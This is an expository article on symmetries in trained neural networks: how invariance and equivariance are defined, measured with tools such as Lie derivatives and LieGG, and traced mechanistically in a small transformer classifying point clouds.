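# Symmetries and Invariances in Trained Neural Networks: Reading Them Off, Enforcing Them, and Their Relation to Conservation Laws

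## What does it mean for a trained model to have a symmetry?

A symmetry of an object is a transformation that leaves a specified property of the object unchanged. For example, a quarter turn about the centre of a square is a symmetry of its outline. If we paint one corner red, the quarter turn still preserves the outline but no longer preserves the colouring. Most of the difficulty in applying the idea to machine learning comes from keeping track of which object and which property are meant.

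A neural network is a function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. Training sets the weights by fitting examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. The trained network may give the same answer when someone shifts or rotates its input, and some changes to its weights may not affect what it computes. In the conference tutorial *Recent developments in geometric machine learning*, Jegelka and Tahmasebi (2025) say that symmetric models need less data because they have fewer degrees of freedom to fit, and that they hold up better on inputs unlike the training examples. Symmetry is also worth studying in existing networks because it is one of the few properties of a trained network that has an exact definition. This makes it a fair test of whether people can work out what a network does from its internals and then use what they learn.

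### Quarter turns of a four-pixel image

Take an image of four pixels with brightnesses p, q, r and s, listed clockwise from the top left. A clockwise quarter turn, g, moves each value one corner along:

```
p  q            s  p
        →
s  r            r  q
```

A quarter turn changes the list (p, q, r, s) to (s, p, q, r). The turns by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, which is a set of transformations where combining any two or reversing any one gives a transformation that is also in the set. The orbit of an image is the set of all images that the group produces from it. A single bright pixel on a dark ground has an orbit of four images, two bright pixels on a diagonal have an orbit of two, and a uniform grey image has an orbit containing only itself.

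The pixel sum p + q + r + s is an invariant function of the image, meaning that f(gx) = f(x) for every turn g. The function that returns the top-left pixel is not invariant, because turning the image puts a different pixel's value there.

Between these two cases sits a more interesting one. Put a detector at each corner, all four following the same rule, say "output the amount by which this pixel exceeds one half, or zero". Call the outputs (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄). After a quarter turn they read (h₄, h₁, h₂, h₃). The outputs have changed, but in a way that anyone can predict from the turn alone, without seeing the image. This is equivariance, f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x), and ρ(g) is the action matrix, the matrix by which the transformation acts on the outputs:

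```
        0 0 0 1
ρ(g) =  1 0 0 0
        0 1 0 0
        0 0 1 0
```

Two quarter turns correspond to multiplying by this matrix twice, and four give the identity. In general, the action matrices must satisfy ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h) for any two transformations g and h. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which ρ(g) is the identity for every g. If the four detectors had different thresholds, equivariance would fail, because a bright pixel would produce a different response at each corner.

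The four numbers also split into parts that don't mix when the image is rotated. The sum p + q + r + s stays the same. The alternating sum p − q + r − s changes sign at each quarter turn. The pair (p − r, q − s) rotates by 90 degrees, like the coordinates of an arrow, and no nonzero real combination of the two becomes a multiple of itself. These three parts are the irreducible components of the image, meaning that each transforms only within itself and can't be split further. The same decomposition applies to molecules in three dimensions, with scalars and vectors in place of sums and pairs.

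Quarter turns make a discrete group, whose members one can list and check one by one. (A 45-degree turn would not even map the four pixels onto one another.) Rotations of a point in the plane by any angle make a continuous group, and checking every angle is out of the question. The way round this is the generator, the infinitesimal transformation from which the whole family grows. Rotating the point (x, y) by a tiny angle ε moves it to roughly (x − εy, y + εx), so the generator is the matrix that sends (x, y) to (−y, x). Many tiny steps in succession give any rotation. A smooth function f is therefore invariant under all rotations exactly when it does not change along that small step:

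−y ∂f/∂x + x ∂f/∂y = 0

The squared distance x² + y² is invariant under rotation because the two terms of its derivative along the rotation, −2xy and 2xy, cancel. The function f = x is not invariant, since its derivative is −y. Otto, Zolman and colleagues (2025) build a general method on this test in *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning*. For a connected continuous group, they check one linear condition per generator instead of a separate condition for each of infinitely many transformations. Rotations in three dimensions have three generators, so they need three conditions. Reflections need a separate check, because no sequence of small rotations produces a reflection.

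### Symmetry of what?

The claim that a model is rotationally symmetric can be about the physical system, the training data, the learned function, or the weights. Suppose a network predicts a water molecule's energy from the positions of its three atoms. The physical system is symmetric because the real energy does not depend on the molecule's orientation. If the training database stores every molecule with the oxygen atom on top, the data lack this symmetry. The learned function may or may not give the right energy for a molecule lying on its side, because the data don't determine this. Regardless, one can swap two of the network's internal units, together with their connections, without changing the function. This is a symmetry of the weights and is unrelated to rotating the molecule.

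Symmetric data do not guarantee a symmetric function either. Suppose we train a linear model to output the sum of the pixels in a 2×2 image, but use only uniform grey images. A quarter turn leaves every training image unchanged, yet a model that returns four times the top-left pixel fits the data perfectly and is not invariant to quarter turns. Sometimes the task rules the symmetry out. Otto and colleagues give the example of written characters, which keep their meaning when shifted or resized but not when rotated (6 becomes 9) or mirrored (b becomes d).

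The function a trained model computes has an input symmetry if it is invariant or equivariant under a transformation of its inputs. This is usually what people mean when they call a model symmetric.

Physical symmetries belong to the laws of the system that a model imitates. Otto and colleagues list the symmetries of special relativity, where the laws take the same form after shifts in space and time, rotations, and changes to a frame moving at constant velocity. They note that gravity, friction and other external forces can break some or all of these symmetries in a given problem. Noether's theorem connects such continuous symmetries to conservation laws, but a learned model need not have the symmetries or obey the conservation laws.

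Parameter symmetries are the least familiar kind. The smallest two-layer network is y = abx, where a and b are the weights. Multiplying a by any non-zero number c and dividing b by c leaves the output unchanged for every x. For example, the weights a = 2, b = 3 and the weights a = 4, b = 1.5 both give y = 6x. The orbit of these weights, meaning all the settings reached by varying c, is the hyperbola ab = 6. Training in very small steps conserves a² − b² as a consequence of this symmetry. The symmetry does not make the network invariant to changes in its input, since y = 6x still changes whenever x does.

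In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) define a parameter symmetry in general as a transformation g of the weights that satisfies f(gθ, x) = f(θ, x) for all weights θ and all inputs x. They also work out which symmetries come with which network components. In a network of two linear layers, an invertible matrix takes the place of c. If there is a ReLU between the layers, which passes positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, the matrix can only rescale individual units by positive factors and permute them. The literature also uses the term more loosely, for weight changes that alter the function but not the loss, the score that training minimises. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a linear network whose loss depends only on inner products between its outputs, so that rotating all the outputs together leaves the loss unchanged. *Discovering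 Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) extends the idea to weight changes that depend on the batch of data. From here on, "parameter symmetry" without qualification means the strict kind, which preserves the function.

### Built in or learned, and how a transformer does both

An architecture can have a built-in input symmetry, meaning one that holds for every setting of the weights. For example, a linear layer from four pixels to four outputs has 16 weights. If the layer is required to commute with the quarter turn, each row of its weight matrix must be a shifted copy of the row above, which leaves 4 free weights. Jegelka and Tahmasebi derive this sharing pattern for shifts of any length. A stack of such layers, followed by a sum over the outputs, is invariant before and after training, provided any nonlinearity treats the four outputs alike.

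A learned symmetry has no such guarantee. It usually comes from data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the examples. A linear model trained that way on the pixel sum might end with weights of 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00. Its output then shifts by up to 0.02 as a single pixel of brightness 1 moves round the corners. This approximate invariance is good enough for many purposes, and we can measure the discrepancy. Built-in symmetries are exact apart from rounding, but learned ones are almost always approximate, with an error that depends on the input as well as the model.

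Many of the models that researchers analyse are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives a list of tokens, which may be pieces of text, atoms or points in space, and holds a vector for each. Attention lets tokens exchange information. It multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the inner product of every query with every key, converts each query's scores into positive proportions that add up to one (softmax), and gives each token the sum of the values weighted by these proportions. A small network, the MLP, then processes each token's vector separately. Residual connections add the output of each of these steps to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at any depth is the initial one plus the outputs of all components up to that point. *Understanding AI from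 the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this running total as a shared communication channel, which is one reason transformers lend themselves to analysis. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales each token's vector to mean zero and standard deviation one, then applies a learned scale and offset. It usually acts just before attention and again just before the MLP.

These operations don't depend on the order of the list, so shuffling the tokens shuffles the output vectors in the same way. The bare architecture therefore has built-in permutation equivariance. Language models add information about position because word order matters in language. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, left out this positional information and trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes from sets of points. Their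 model was permutation equivariant by construction, but its invariance to rotation came only from training on rotated copies and was approximate. Since one network can have both exact and approximate symmetries, whether a transformer is symmetric has to be asked separately for each symmetry.

Attention also has a parameter symmetry of the y = abx type. The scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so we can multiply one by an invertible matrix and undo this in the other without changing the scores. The individual entries of a query vector therefore have no fixed meaning. Reading a symmetry off the weights requires quantities that this change does not affect, such as the product.

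### The same outputs from a different computation

Passing every behavioural test of invariance does not show that a network has the symmetry somewhere in its internal workings. For example, two networks can compute the pixel sum in different ways. One has a single hidden unit, p + q + r + s, and outputs its value. The other has two hidden units, p + q for the top row and r + s for the bottom row, and outputs their sum. Both networks give the same output for every possible image.

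The hidden layer of the two-unit network is not equivariant to the quarter turn. A bright pixel at the top left and a bright pixel at the top right both give the activations (1, 0). After a clockwise quarter turn, the first image still gives (1, 0), but the second gives (0, 1). No action matrix can map (1, 0) to both. The invariance appears only at the output, where the network combines the two activations. Raising the outgoing weight of the top-row unit by 10 per cent breaks the invariance, whereas the same change to the single-unit network scales its output and leaves the invariance intact.

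Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found something much like this in trained networks. They used pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing favourites from successive generations. Each picture is the output of a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so a picture has left-right symmetry if the network's output stays the same when the horizontal coordinate changes sign. They took a network that draws a nearly symmetric skull, gave the same layered architecture fresh random weights, and trained it by stochastic gradient descent until it drew an effectively identical skull. Because the networks' inputs vary in only two coordinates, they could draw every hidden unit's activity as an image. The mirror symmetry appears in early layers of the bred network and persists,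 whereas in the trained network it appears only at the output layer, after 12 layers of patchwork patterns.

They then varied single weights. In the bred network, this mostly preserved the symmetry and changed recognisable features, such as how far the mouth opens; one weight made the skull wink. In the trained network, almost any such change broke the symmetry incoherently. The trained network could have held tidy features in rotated coordinates, where unit-by-unit pictures would miss them. Kumar and colleagues tested for this by perturbing the weights in ways that do not depend on the choice of coordinates, and the disorder remained. The evidence comes from a handful of pictures drawn by tiny networks, and humans steered the evolution of one set of these networks. It shows that ordinary training can produce symmetric output without internal symmetry, but not how often this happens in large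 models.

### What makes a finding actionable

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out how a network computes its outputs by studying its weights and activations (the numbers its inner layers compute for a given input). The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) connects this understanding to concrete goals in science and engineering. The two pixel-sum networks give the same output for every input, so we can only tell them apart as they stand by examining their weights and activations.

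It is fair to ask whether looking for symmetries in trained models is useful. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide decisions aimed at something other than interpretability itself. They grade it by how concretely it specifies the action and how well validated the benefit is. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, instead call a definition of interpretability actionable if it informs model design and yields testable conditions. Their symmetries concern the relation between a model and its human user, and have little to do with transformations of the input such as rotation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that a list of desirable symmetries doesn't explain how violating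 one leads to a concrete failure, and this objection also applies to rotations.

A workable standard for a finding about a symmetry in a trained model is that it yields a test, an intervention or a design choice that was not available before. In the two-unit network, the discovery that invariance depends on two outgoing weights being equal meets this standard. It predicts which small changes to the weights will break the invariance, which can be tested. It also suggests setting the weights equal again if later training drives them apart, and gives a designer a reason to use one shared weight from the start. Such repairs may be less reliable in real networks. Barez and colleagues warn that identifying a mechanism, even with causal confirmation, does not automatically bring reliable control over the behaviour, so each proposed repair needs its own test.

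## How can a learned symmetry be measured or discovered?

Learned symmetries are approximate, so we want to measure how far a network deviates from exact symmetry. If we already know which transformations should leave the output unchanged, we can apply them and compare the outputs. Otherwise, we have to solve for the transformations.

### Comparing outputs over an orbit

A classifier usually computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts the list of logits into probabilities with a softmax. We can compare outputs at either stage. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, define an error for each. With f(x) as the list of logits, the logit invariance error is

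½ ‖f(x) − f(gx)‖²

summed over inputs x and transformations g. The second error uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted probabilities:

KL = Σₖ pₖ(x) log( pₖ(x) / pₖ(gx) )

where pₖ is the probability of class k. This is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and it is large when the network gives a low probability on gx to a class it favoured on x.

Suppose a two-class network returns logits (2, 0) for an upright image and (5, 3) for the rotated one. The logit error is 9, but the KL error is zero because adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. A zero logit error implies a zero KL error, but not the reverse. The KL error can also miss changes in a very confident network. If the logits go from (20, 0) to (15, 0), the KL error is less than a millionth, even though the network's margin has shrunk by a quarter. Doubling every logit quadruples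 the logit error without changing any decision, so the logit error is a poor way to compare networks with different output scales.

Both errors are zero for a network that gives the same output for every input, so it makes sense to report accuracy next to them. Santos-Escriche and colleagues report accuracy alongside the KL error, which they average over sampled transformations. They also left the error out of the training objective, so the network was not directly trained to make it low.

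For outputs that should change with the input, the natural error measure is ‖f(gx) − ρ(g)f(x)‖², which requires knowing the action matrix ρ(g). This matrix is easy to specify for a predicted force, which should rotate with the molecule, but hard to specify for a hidden layer, because nobody chose how its activations should transform. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) give the example of a standard image filter that detects horizontal changes in brightness. Rotating the image by 180 degrees rotates the filter's output and flips its sign. If ρ(g) includes only the rotation, the measured error is large even though the filter is exactly equivariant to half turns.

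### The response to a very small transformation

With a continuous group we would also have to choose which angles to sample. The Lie derivative avoids this choice by measuring the response to an infinitesimal transformation. Rotate the input by an angle t, run the network, and undo the rotation on the output:

Fₜ(x) = ρ(gₜ)⁻¹ f(gₜx)

For an equivariant network, Fₜ(x) equals f(x) at every t. The Lie derivative Lf is the rate at which Fₜ(x) changes at t = 0. By the product rule,

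Lf(x) = J(x)Ax − Bf(x)

Here A and B are the generators of the rotation on inputs and outputs, and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The first term is the actual change in the output when the input rotates slightly, and the second is the change that exact symmetry requires. For an invariant output, B is zero, so the condition reduces to the test from the previous section, −y ∂f/∂x + x ∂f/∂y = 0.

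For example, suppose a layer applies a ReLU to each coordinate of a point in the plane, and its output should rotate with the point. At (1, 1), the ReLU leaves the point unchanged, and the Lie derivative is zero. At (1, −1), the output is (1, 0). A small turn moves the input in the direction (1, 1). The ReLU zeroes the second coordinate, so the output moves in the direction (1, 0) when it should move in the direction (0, 1). The Lie derivative is the difference, (1, −1).

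The Lie derivative Lf(x) depends on the input x, so in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) average ‖Lf(x)‖² over the data and divide by the number of outputs. They call the result the local equivariance error (LEE).

The Lie derivative also obeys a chain rule. For a layer h followed by a layer f,

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J_f(h(x)) · (Lh)(x)

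In a deep network, the total error is the sum of each layer's own error multiplied by the Jacobian of everything after it. This follows from inserting ρ(gₜ)ρ(gₜ)⁻¹ between the layers. The pair cancels, so the network's output is unchanged, but each layer now has its own transformed version, and the chain rule gives the sum. For example, if the ReLU layer above feeds into u² + v², the second layer is rotation invariant and adds no error. Its gradient at (1, 0) is (2, 0), and multiplying this by the ReLU layer's error, (1, −1), gives 2. This matches the rate at which the two-layer function changes, 2 per radian, and all of that change comes from the ReLU.

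### Convolutional networks and vision transformers in 2022

Gruver and colleagues measured how stable 410 pretrained image classifiers were under small shifts of the image. Some were convolutional networks, which build in translation symmetry by applying the same small filters at every position, and others were vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and treat each patch as a token. At equal test accuracy, there was no significant difference in stability between the two kinds. More accurate models had lower shift errors whatever their architecture, and a larger model, more data or a better training recipe often reduced the error by more than a filter designed to reduce it. The models tested are now old.

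The layer-by-layer split suggested that aliasing was the main cause. A pixel grid can't represent detail finer than its spacing, so it records that detail as a coarser pattern. On a row of eight pixels, for example, a wave with six cycles can give the same values as a wave with two. If the six-cycle wave moves slightly to the right, the pixels show a two-cycle wave moving left three times as far. A layer that reduces the resolution therefore breaks translation symmetry, and so does a ReLU, because its sharp corner creates detail too fine for the grid. Much of the error in the convolutional networks came from these two sources. In the transformers, the largest share came from cutting the image into patches at the start. Tests that shift images by whole pixels don't detect any of the error from the nonlinearities.

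Four years later, Schlesinger and colleagues tested the measure on networks whose symmetry they knew. They used a variant of LEE that divides by the size of the output, and applied it to the features of four models of two-dimensional point clouds. The exactly equivariant model ranked last, with an error of 1.00, and an untrained network ranked first, with 0.25. The equivariant model's error was high because the calculation used the wrong action matrix for its features. The untrained network's error was low because its features were nearly constant, so they hardly responded to any change in the input, including rotation.

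This doesn't undo the comparison of the 410 classifiers: class probabilities should simply stay put, so the right action is known.

The layer-by-layer split depends on the guess for ρ, since a different guess shifts error from one layer to another. The total is correct even if the guess is wrong, because the inserted pair ρ(gₜ)ρ(gₜ)⁻¹ cancels for any ρ.

Schlesinger and colleagues propose a test that does not require guessing how the activations transform. It computes the inner product between every pair of activation vectors for a batch of inputs, then does the same for the rotated batch. If the action matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles, the two tables of inner products must match. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well they match, and a score below 1 rules out exact equivariance of this kind. On the same four models, 1 − CKA increased in the expected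 order: zero for the equivariant model, 0.009 for the one trained with augmentation, 0.042 for the one trained without it, and 0.46 for the untrained one. A score of 1 does not show how the activations transform, because an invariant layer and a layer whose features rotate both score 1. Splitting the activations into irreducible components can distinguish the two.

### Solving for an unknown symmetry

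All of these measures start from a transformation that somebody chose. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, work in the other direction, from a trained network to the generators of its symmetries. The method rests on the fact that the invariance condition is linear in the generator:

1. Write the unknown generator as a matrix H, so that a small transformation moves x to x + εHx.
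2. At each data point, require that this step leaves the output unchanged: Σᵢⱼ (∂f/∂xᵢ) Hᵢⱼ xⱼ = 0. Automatic differentiation supplies the gradient, so only the entries of H are unknown.
3. Stack these equations into a matrix E, with one row per data point and one column per entry of H.
4. Find the directions that E sends to zero, or nearly so, with a singular value decomposition. These are the generators.
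5. Exponentiate a generator to get the full family of transformations.

Take f(x, y) = x² + y², with gradient (2x, 2y), and let H have rows (a, b) and (c, d). The condition at a point (x, y) becomes

2ax² + 2(b + c)xy + 2dy² = 0

The data points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give three equations in the unknowns (a, b, c, d):

```
     2 0 0 0
E =  0 0 0 2
     2 2 2 2
```

The first row forces a = 0, the second forces d = 0, and the third then gives b = −c. Up to scale, the only solution is the generator of rotations, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x).

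Suppose training produced x² + 1.1y² instead. The equations still have an exact solution, with b = −1.1c, but it moves points around an ellipse, so the network has a perfect symmetry that is not the intended one. Moskalev and colleagues therefore report two numbers. Symmetry variance is the smallest squared singular value of E divided by the number of data points, which measures how invariant the network is along the best direction found. Symmetry bias is the distance between that direction and the true generator, when the generator is known. In the ellipse example, the variance is zero but the bias is positive.

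The cleanest test used a function of two five-dimensional vectors that does not change when both vectors rotate together. Rotations in five dimensions have ten generators, and an ordinary network trained on this function had ten directions with singular values near zero, all matching rotations. More training data made the network more invariant along them. In a control test on an untrained network with the symmetry built in, the method found the right generators with zero variance.

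For a 28 × 28 image, which has 784 pixels, H would have more than 600,000 entries, so Moskalev and colleagues restricted the search to linear maps of the image plane. These maps have four unknowns and cover rotation, scaling and shearing, but not shifts. Within this family, the method recovered rotation from networks trained on rotated handwritten digits. A two-layer network had learned a noisier version of rotation, mixed with scaling and shearing, than a six-layer network with four times as many weights, and neither was fully invariant. "Discovery" here means picking out rotation from a short list of candidates, which is much easier than finding it among all possible changes to an image.

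LieGG, like any method built on generators, can't find reflections. It also assumes that the output is invariant, and when Schlesinger and colleagues applied it to an exactly equivariant layer, it found no symmetry. Otto and colleagues remove the invariance assumption by including the change in the output in the condition, Lf = 0, which they solve for the generator. For a fixed function, the solutions are the generators of the largest connected group of symmetries among the candidates. They point out that the same equation can also be used to build in a symmetry, by fixing the generator and constraining the function.

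### Does training on one input help its transformed copies?

In January 2026 a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory took a different approach, looking at how training updates spread over an orbit. Amarel, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Geometry of Partial Differential Equation Emulators*, take a small training step on an input x and compute how much it lowers the loss on a transformed copy gx. To first order, the reduction is proportional to

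∇C(gx)ᵀ M⁻¹ ∇C(x)

where C is the loss and the gradients are with respect to the weights. The matrix M accounts for how strongly each change of the weights alters the predictions. They then rescale the result so that an input's influence on itself is 1.

The pixel-sum task illustrates this measure. In a linear model with four separate weights, training on an image with one bright pixel at the top left changes only the first weight. The output for its rotated copy depends only on the second weight, so the influence is zero. If all four pixels share one weight, the influence is 1. The four-weight model can still become invariant if the training data include all four positions, so low influence matters most when some of the copies are missing.

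Amarel and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, without data augmentation, to predict the next state of a fluid from the current one. Both learned to treat shifted flows alike, with a median relative error of about one per cent or less, and training on one flow generally improved predictions for its shifted copies, an effect called influence. They learned only some of the rotations and reflections of a square. On flows governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, both networks handled the half turn and the two diagonal reflections, but the error was nearly ten thousand times larger for the quarter turns and the other two reflections. The starting states in the data were symmetric only under the first set. Influence was close to zero for exactly the transformations that failed, and saved checkpoints show that the two sets started out alike and diverged early in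 training.

This striking match is the study's best case. On a second dataset, of compressible gas flows, the networks handled all the turns and reflections about equally well, and the correlation between error and influence was only −0.17. For the transformer on shifted Navier–Stokes flows, the error rose and fell in bands that the influence did not follow. The study also measured error and influence without manipulating either, so missing orientations in the data could cause both the low influence and the high error. A reasonable next experiment would be to add some quarter-turned flows to the training data and see whether influence or error changes first.

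### What a low error leaves open

Low error on sampled transformations doesn't guarantee low error on the ones in between. Suppose a network adds sin 16θ to the right answer, where θ is the orientation of the input. A test at 16 evenly spaced rotations finds no error, yet the output can change by up to 2 between those rotations. The Lie derivative detects this error, but even when it is small, the changes can add up over a large rotation. An output that drifts by 0.01 per degree can be off by 1.8 after a half turn. Bounding the total change requires the largest Lie derivative along the path, which an average over test images doesn't provide.

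A low error also does not identify the mechanism. The two pixel-sum networks in the previous section both score zero on every comparison of outputs, although only one has an invariant hidden layer. A network can also score well by becoming less sensitive to all changes in its input. Moskalev and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for a linear network, gradient flow on the logit error alone never increases the largest factor by which the network can stretch an input. When they added the logit error to the training objective of a small network classifying digits in four orientations, the error fell from 98.6 to 0.02, and saliency maps, which mark the pixels behind each decision, became much more consistent across orientations. Accuracy fell from 94.0 to 87.9 per cent, which they attribute to this general loss of sensitivity.

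## How does a transformer compute an invariant answer?

A standard transformer has no built-in invariance to rotating, shifting or resizing an object. If a trained transformer gives the same answer for a chair and a rotated chair, something it computes must cancel the rotation. Santos-Escriche and colleagues searched for such computations in a transformer small enough to analyze in detail. It has about 51,000 weights and two blocks, each with one attention head. Each token starts as a linear projection of one point's three coordinates to 64 numbers. After the two blocks, the model sums over the points to predict a class.

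The study's two main datasets were 3D Topology and ModelNet10. 3D Topology, built for the study, has five classes of shape: a sphere, a torus, a double torus, two separate spheres and two linked tori. Stretching or shearing a torus doesn't close its hole, so the correct label stays the same under every transformation in the study. ModelNet10, an existing benchmark, has ten categories of object, with 1,024 points sampled from each object. Training used a limited number of transformed copies of each object, often 16.

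### From easy symmetries to hard ones

Shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and their combinations preserve the angles in an object, but shears and unequal stretches do not. On 3D Topology, the model learned all the angle-preserving groups from few copies per object, with high accuracy and low KL error. It needed far more copies to learn the groups that include shears and unequal stretches, and even then its accuracy was lower and its error higher.

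On ModelNet10, shifts and scaling were the easiest of the angle-preserving groups, rotations and reflections needed more copies, and combinations such as rotations with shifts were harder than any single kind of transformation.

This order also roughly follows the number of generators. Scaling has one, shifts and rotations have three each, rotations with shifts have six, and adding scaling makes seven. The groups with shears have between eight and twelve. Sixteen random samples cover a larger group more thinly, so part of the effect may be unrelated to angles. Thinner coverage probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because on 3D Topology the big drop came between the groups with seven and eight generators.

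### Larger transformations than in training

To see whether the invariance extends past the training examples, Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained on small transformations of ModelNet10 and tested on larger ones:

| Transformation | Training range | Larger test range |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, with or without reflection | 0° to 90° | 90° to 180° |
| Shift | 0 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Scaling | ×1 to ×1.5 | ×1.5 to ×2 |

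Coordinates run from −1 to 1 before the shift, so a shift of more than 2 along an axis moves an object completely out of the region where it started.

They compared the transformer with two other architectures of about the same size, whose outputs also don't depend on the order of the points. DeepSets, from *Deep Sets* (2017), passes each point separately through one network, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a second network. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) proposed a similar design that adds a T-net, a small network that computes a matrix from the whole set of points. Every point is multiplied by this matrix, which can bring objects into a standard pose before the main network processes them.

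All three models handled scaling well, inside and outside the training range. DeepSets did badly on every other transformation, and on the larger shifts it was close to random guessing. PointNet was the most accurate on rotations and reflections, but the transformer came close, even though it has no component dedicated to alignment. On shifts, the transformer had a much smaller invariance error than PointNet and slightly higher accuracy on the larger range. This is probably because PointNet's T-net for the input coordinates outputs a 3 × 3 matrix, which can rotate or stretch an object but can't shift it.

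The transformer also kept most of its accuracy on larger transformations when predicting a property of small molecules. Adding more copies from the training range also improved accuracy outside that range. The model again did worst on shifts. Learned invariance has held up less well in some other models and tasks.

### Rotation: scores that depend on inner products

Santos-Escriche and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence about how the transformer does this. For translation and scale, they present ablations, in which they train a reduced model with only the components that a proposed mechanism needs. This shows whether those components are sufficient. For all three symmetries, they also look in full models for a signature, a pattern in the activations that the mechanism would produce. A signature is weaker evidence, because a different computation could produce the same pattern.

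Attention relates points to one another through scores. Up to a fixed factor, the score of point i with point j is

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ B xⱼ

where B is the product of the query and key matrices. (This is the product that the parameter symmetry of attention leaves unchanged.) A rotation R replaces each x by Rx, so the score becomes xᵢᵀRᵀBRxⱼ. If B is a multiple of the identity, then RᵀBR = B, because RᵀR is the identity. No rotation or reflection then changes any score.

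Take the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). An anticlockwise quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The tables of scores before and after are:

```
                 before     after
B = identity      1 0        1 0
                  0 1        0 1

B = diag(1, 0)    1 0        0 0
                  0 0        0 1
```

With B = diag(1, 0), the score is the product of the two points' first coordinates, and the turn changes it. The first point's attention weights go from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.5 and 0.5.

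An exact multiple of the identity is more than the model needs. A constant added to every score in a row cancels in the softmax, as it does for logits, and no other change of the scores does. So the attention weights survive the rotation exactly when the differences within each row do:

xᵢᵀ (RᵀBR − B)(xⱼ − xₖ) = 0 for all i, j and k

For example, suppose B adds a term to the ordinary inner product, equal to point i's x-coordinate times point j's height. On a tabletop where every point has height 1, the added term in row i is point i's x-coordinate, a. Turning the tabletop upside down about the x-axis puts every point at height −1, and the term becomes −a. Every score in the row drops by 2a, so the attention weights stay the same.

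This derivation treats the tokens as raw coordinates. In the real model, the coordinates first pass through a linear projection and then layer normalisation. B can absorb the projection if it has no offset, but not the normalisation, so the condition is exact only for a simplified layer.

Inner products are a good basis for an invariant answer because they contain everything that rotations and reflections preserve. *Scalars are universal* (Villar, Hogg and colleagues, 2021) builds on the classical theorem that a function of several vectors is invariant under all rotations and reflections exactly when it can be written in terms of their inner products. The theorem holds because the inner products determine the vectors up to a rotation or reflection, so an invariant function can't depend on anything else. An object and its mirror image have the same inner products. A function that is invariant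 under rotations alone may also use determinants, which change sign under reflection.

In a model trained on ModelNet10 with 16 rotated copies of each object, the attention maps (the tables of attention weights) in both blocks stayed nearly constant when new objects were rotated. Training with more copies made the maps more stable. The condition predicts this stability, but the result doesn't show whether B is close to a multiple of the identity or satisfies only the weaker condition.

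An invariant answer also requires more than stable attention. Even if the attention weights stay fixed, the weighted sum of value vectors that each token receives can still rotate with the object. A later step has to turn that sum into numbers that don't rotate, and Santos-Escriche and colleagues do not trace that step.

The same algebra suggests why shears and stretches are hard. Stretching the first two axes by 2 and shrinking the third to a quarter preserves volume but not angles. For a score to be invariant under this transformation, each entry of B would have to stay the same when multiplied by 4, ½ or 1/16. Only zero entries do, so no useful score is invariant under a group that includes this transformation.

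### Translation: subtracting a landmark

A shift changes inner products, so it needs a different treatment. A simple way to remove it is to measure every point from a landmark that moves with the object, such as the first point, x₁. Villar and colleagues prove that every translation-invariant function of n points can be written as a function of the differences x₂ − x₁, …, xₙ − x₁.

Attention with a residual connection can do this subtraction. Write the points as the rows of a matrix X, and the attention weights as a matrix Λ whose rows each sum to one. Then ΛX holds a weighted average of the points for each token. Shifting every point by t gives X + 1tᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. If the shift leaves Λ unchanged, then

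(X + 1tᵀ) − Λ(X + 1tᵀ) = X − ΛX + 1tᵀ − (Λ1)tᵀ = X − ΛX

The last step uses Λ1 = 1, which holds because softmax makes each row of Λ sum to one. (The paper prints Λᵀ in place of Λ in this lemma, but that version fails in general because the columns of Λ need not sum to one.) The residual connection supplies X, and the value matrix can supply the minus sign.

If three points lie on a line at 1, 2 and 6 and all the attention goes to the first point, X − ΛX is (0, 1, 5). If the attention is equal, the layer subtracts the mean, 3, and gives (−2, −1, 3). Adding 10 to every point changes neither result.

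The argument assumes that the shift leaves the attention weights unchanged, which is not true for general scores. Shifting both points by t adds a term tᵀBxⱼ that varies with j. Using the same query q for every token would avoid this. The score would then be qᵀxⱼ, and a shift would add qᵀt to every score, which the softmax cancels. When the scores are far enough apart, nearly all the attention goes to the point furthest in the direction q, wherever the object is. The learned offset in layer normalisation could produce such a query, but whether landmarks are selected this way in trained models is an open question.

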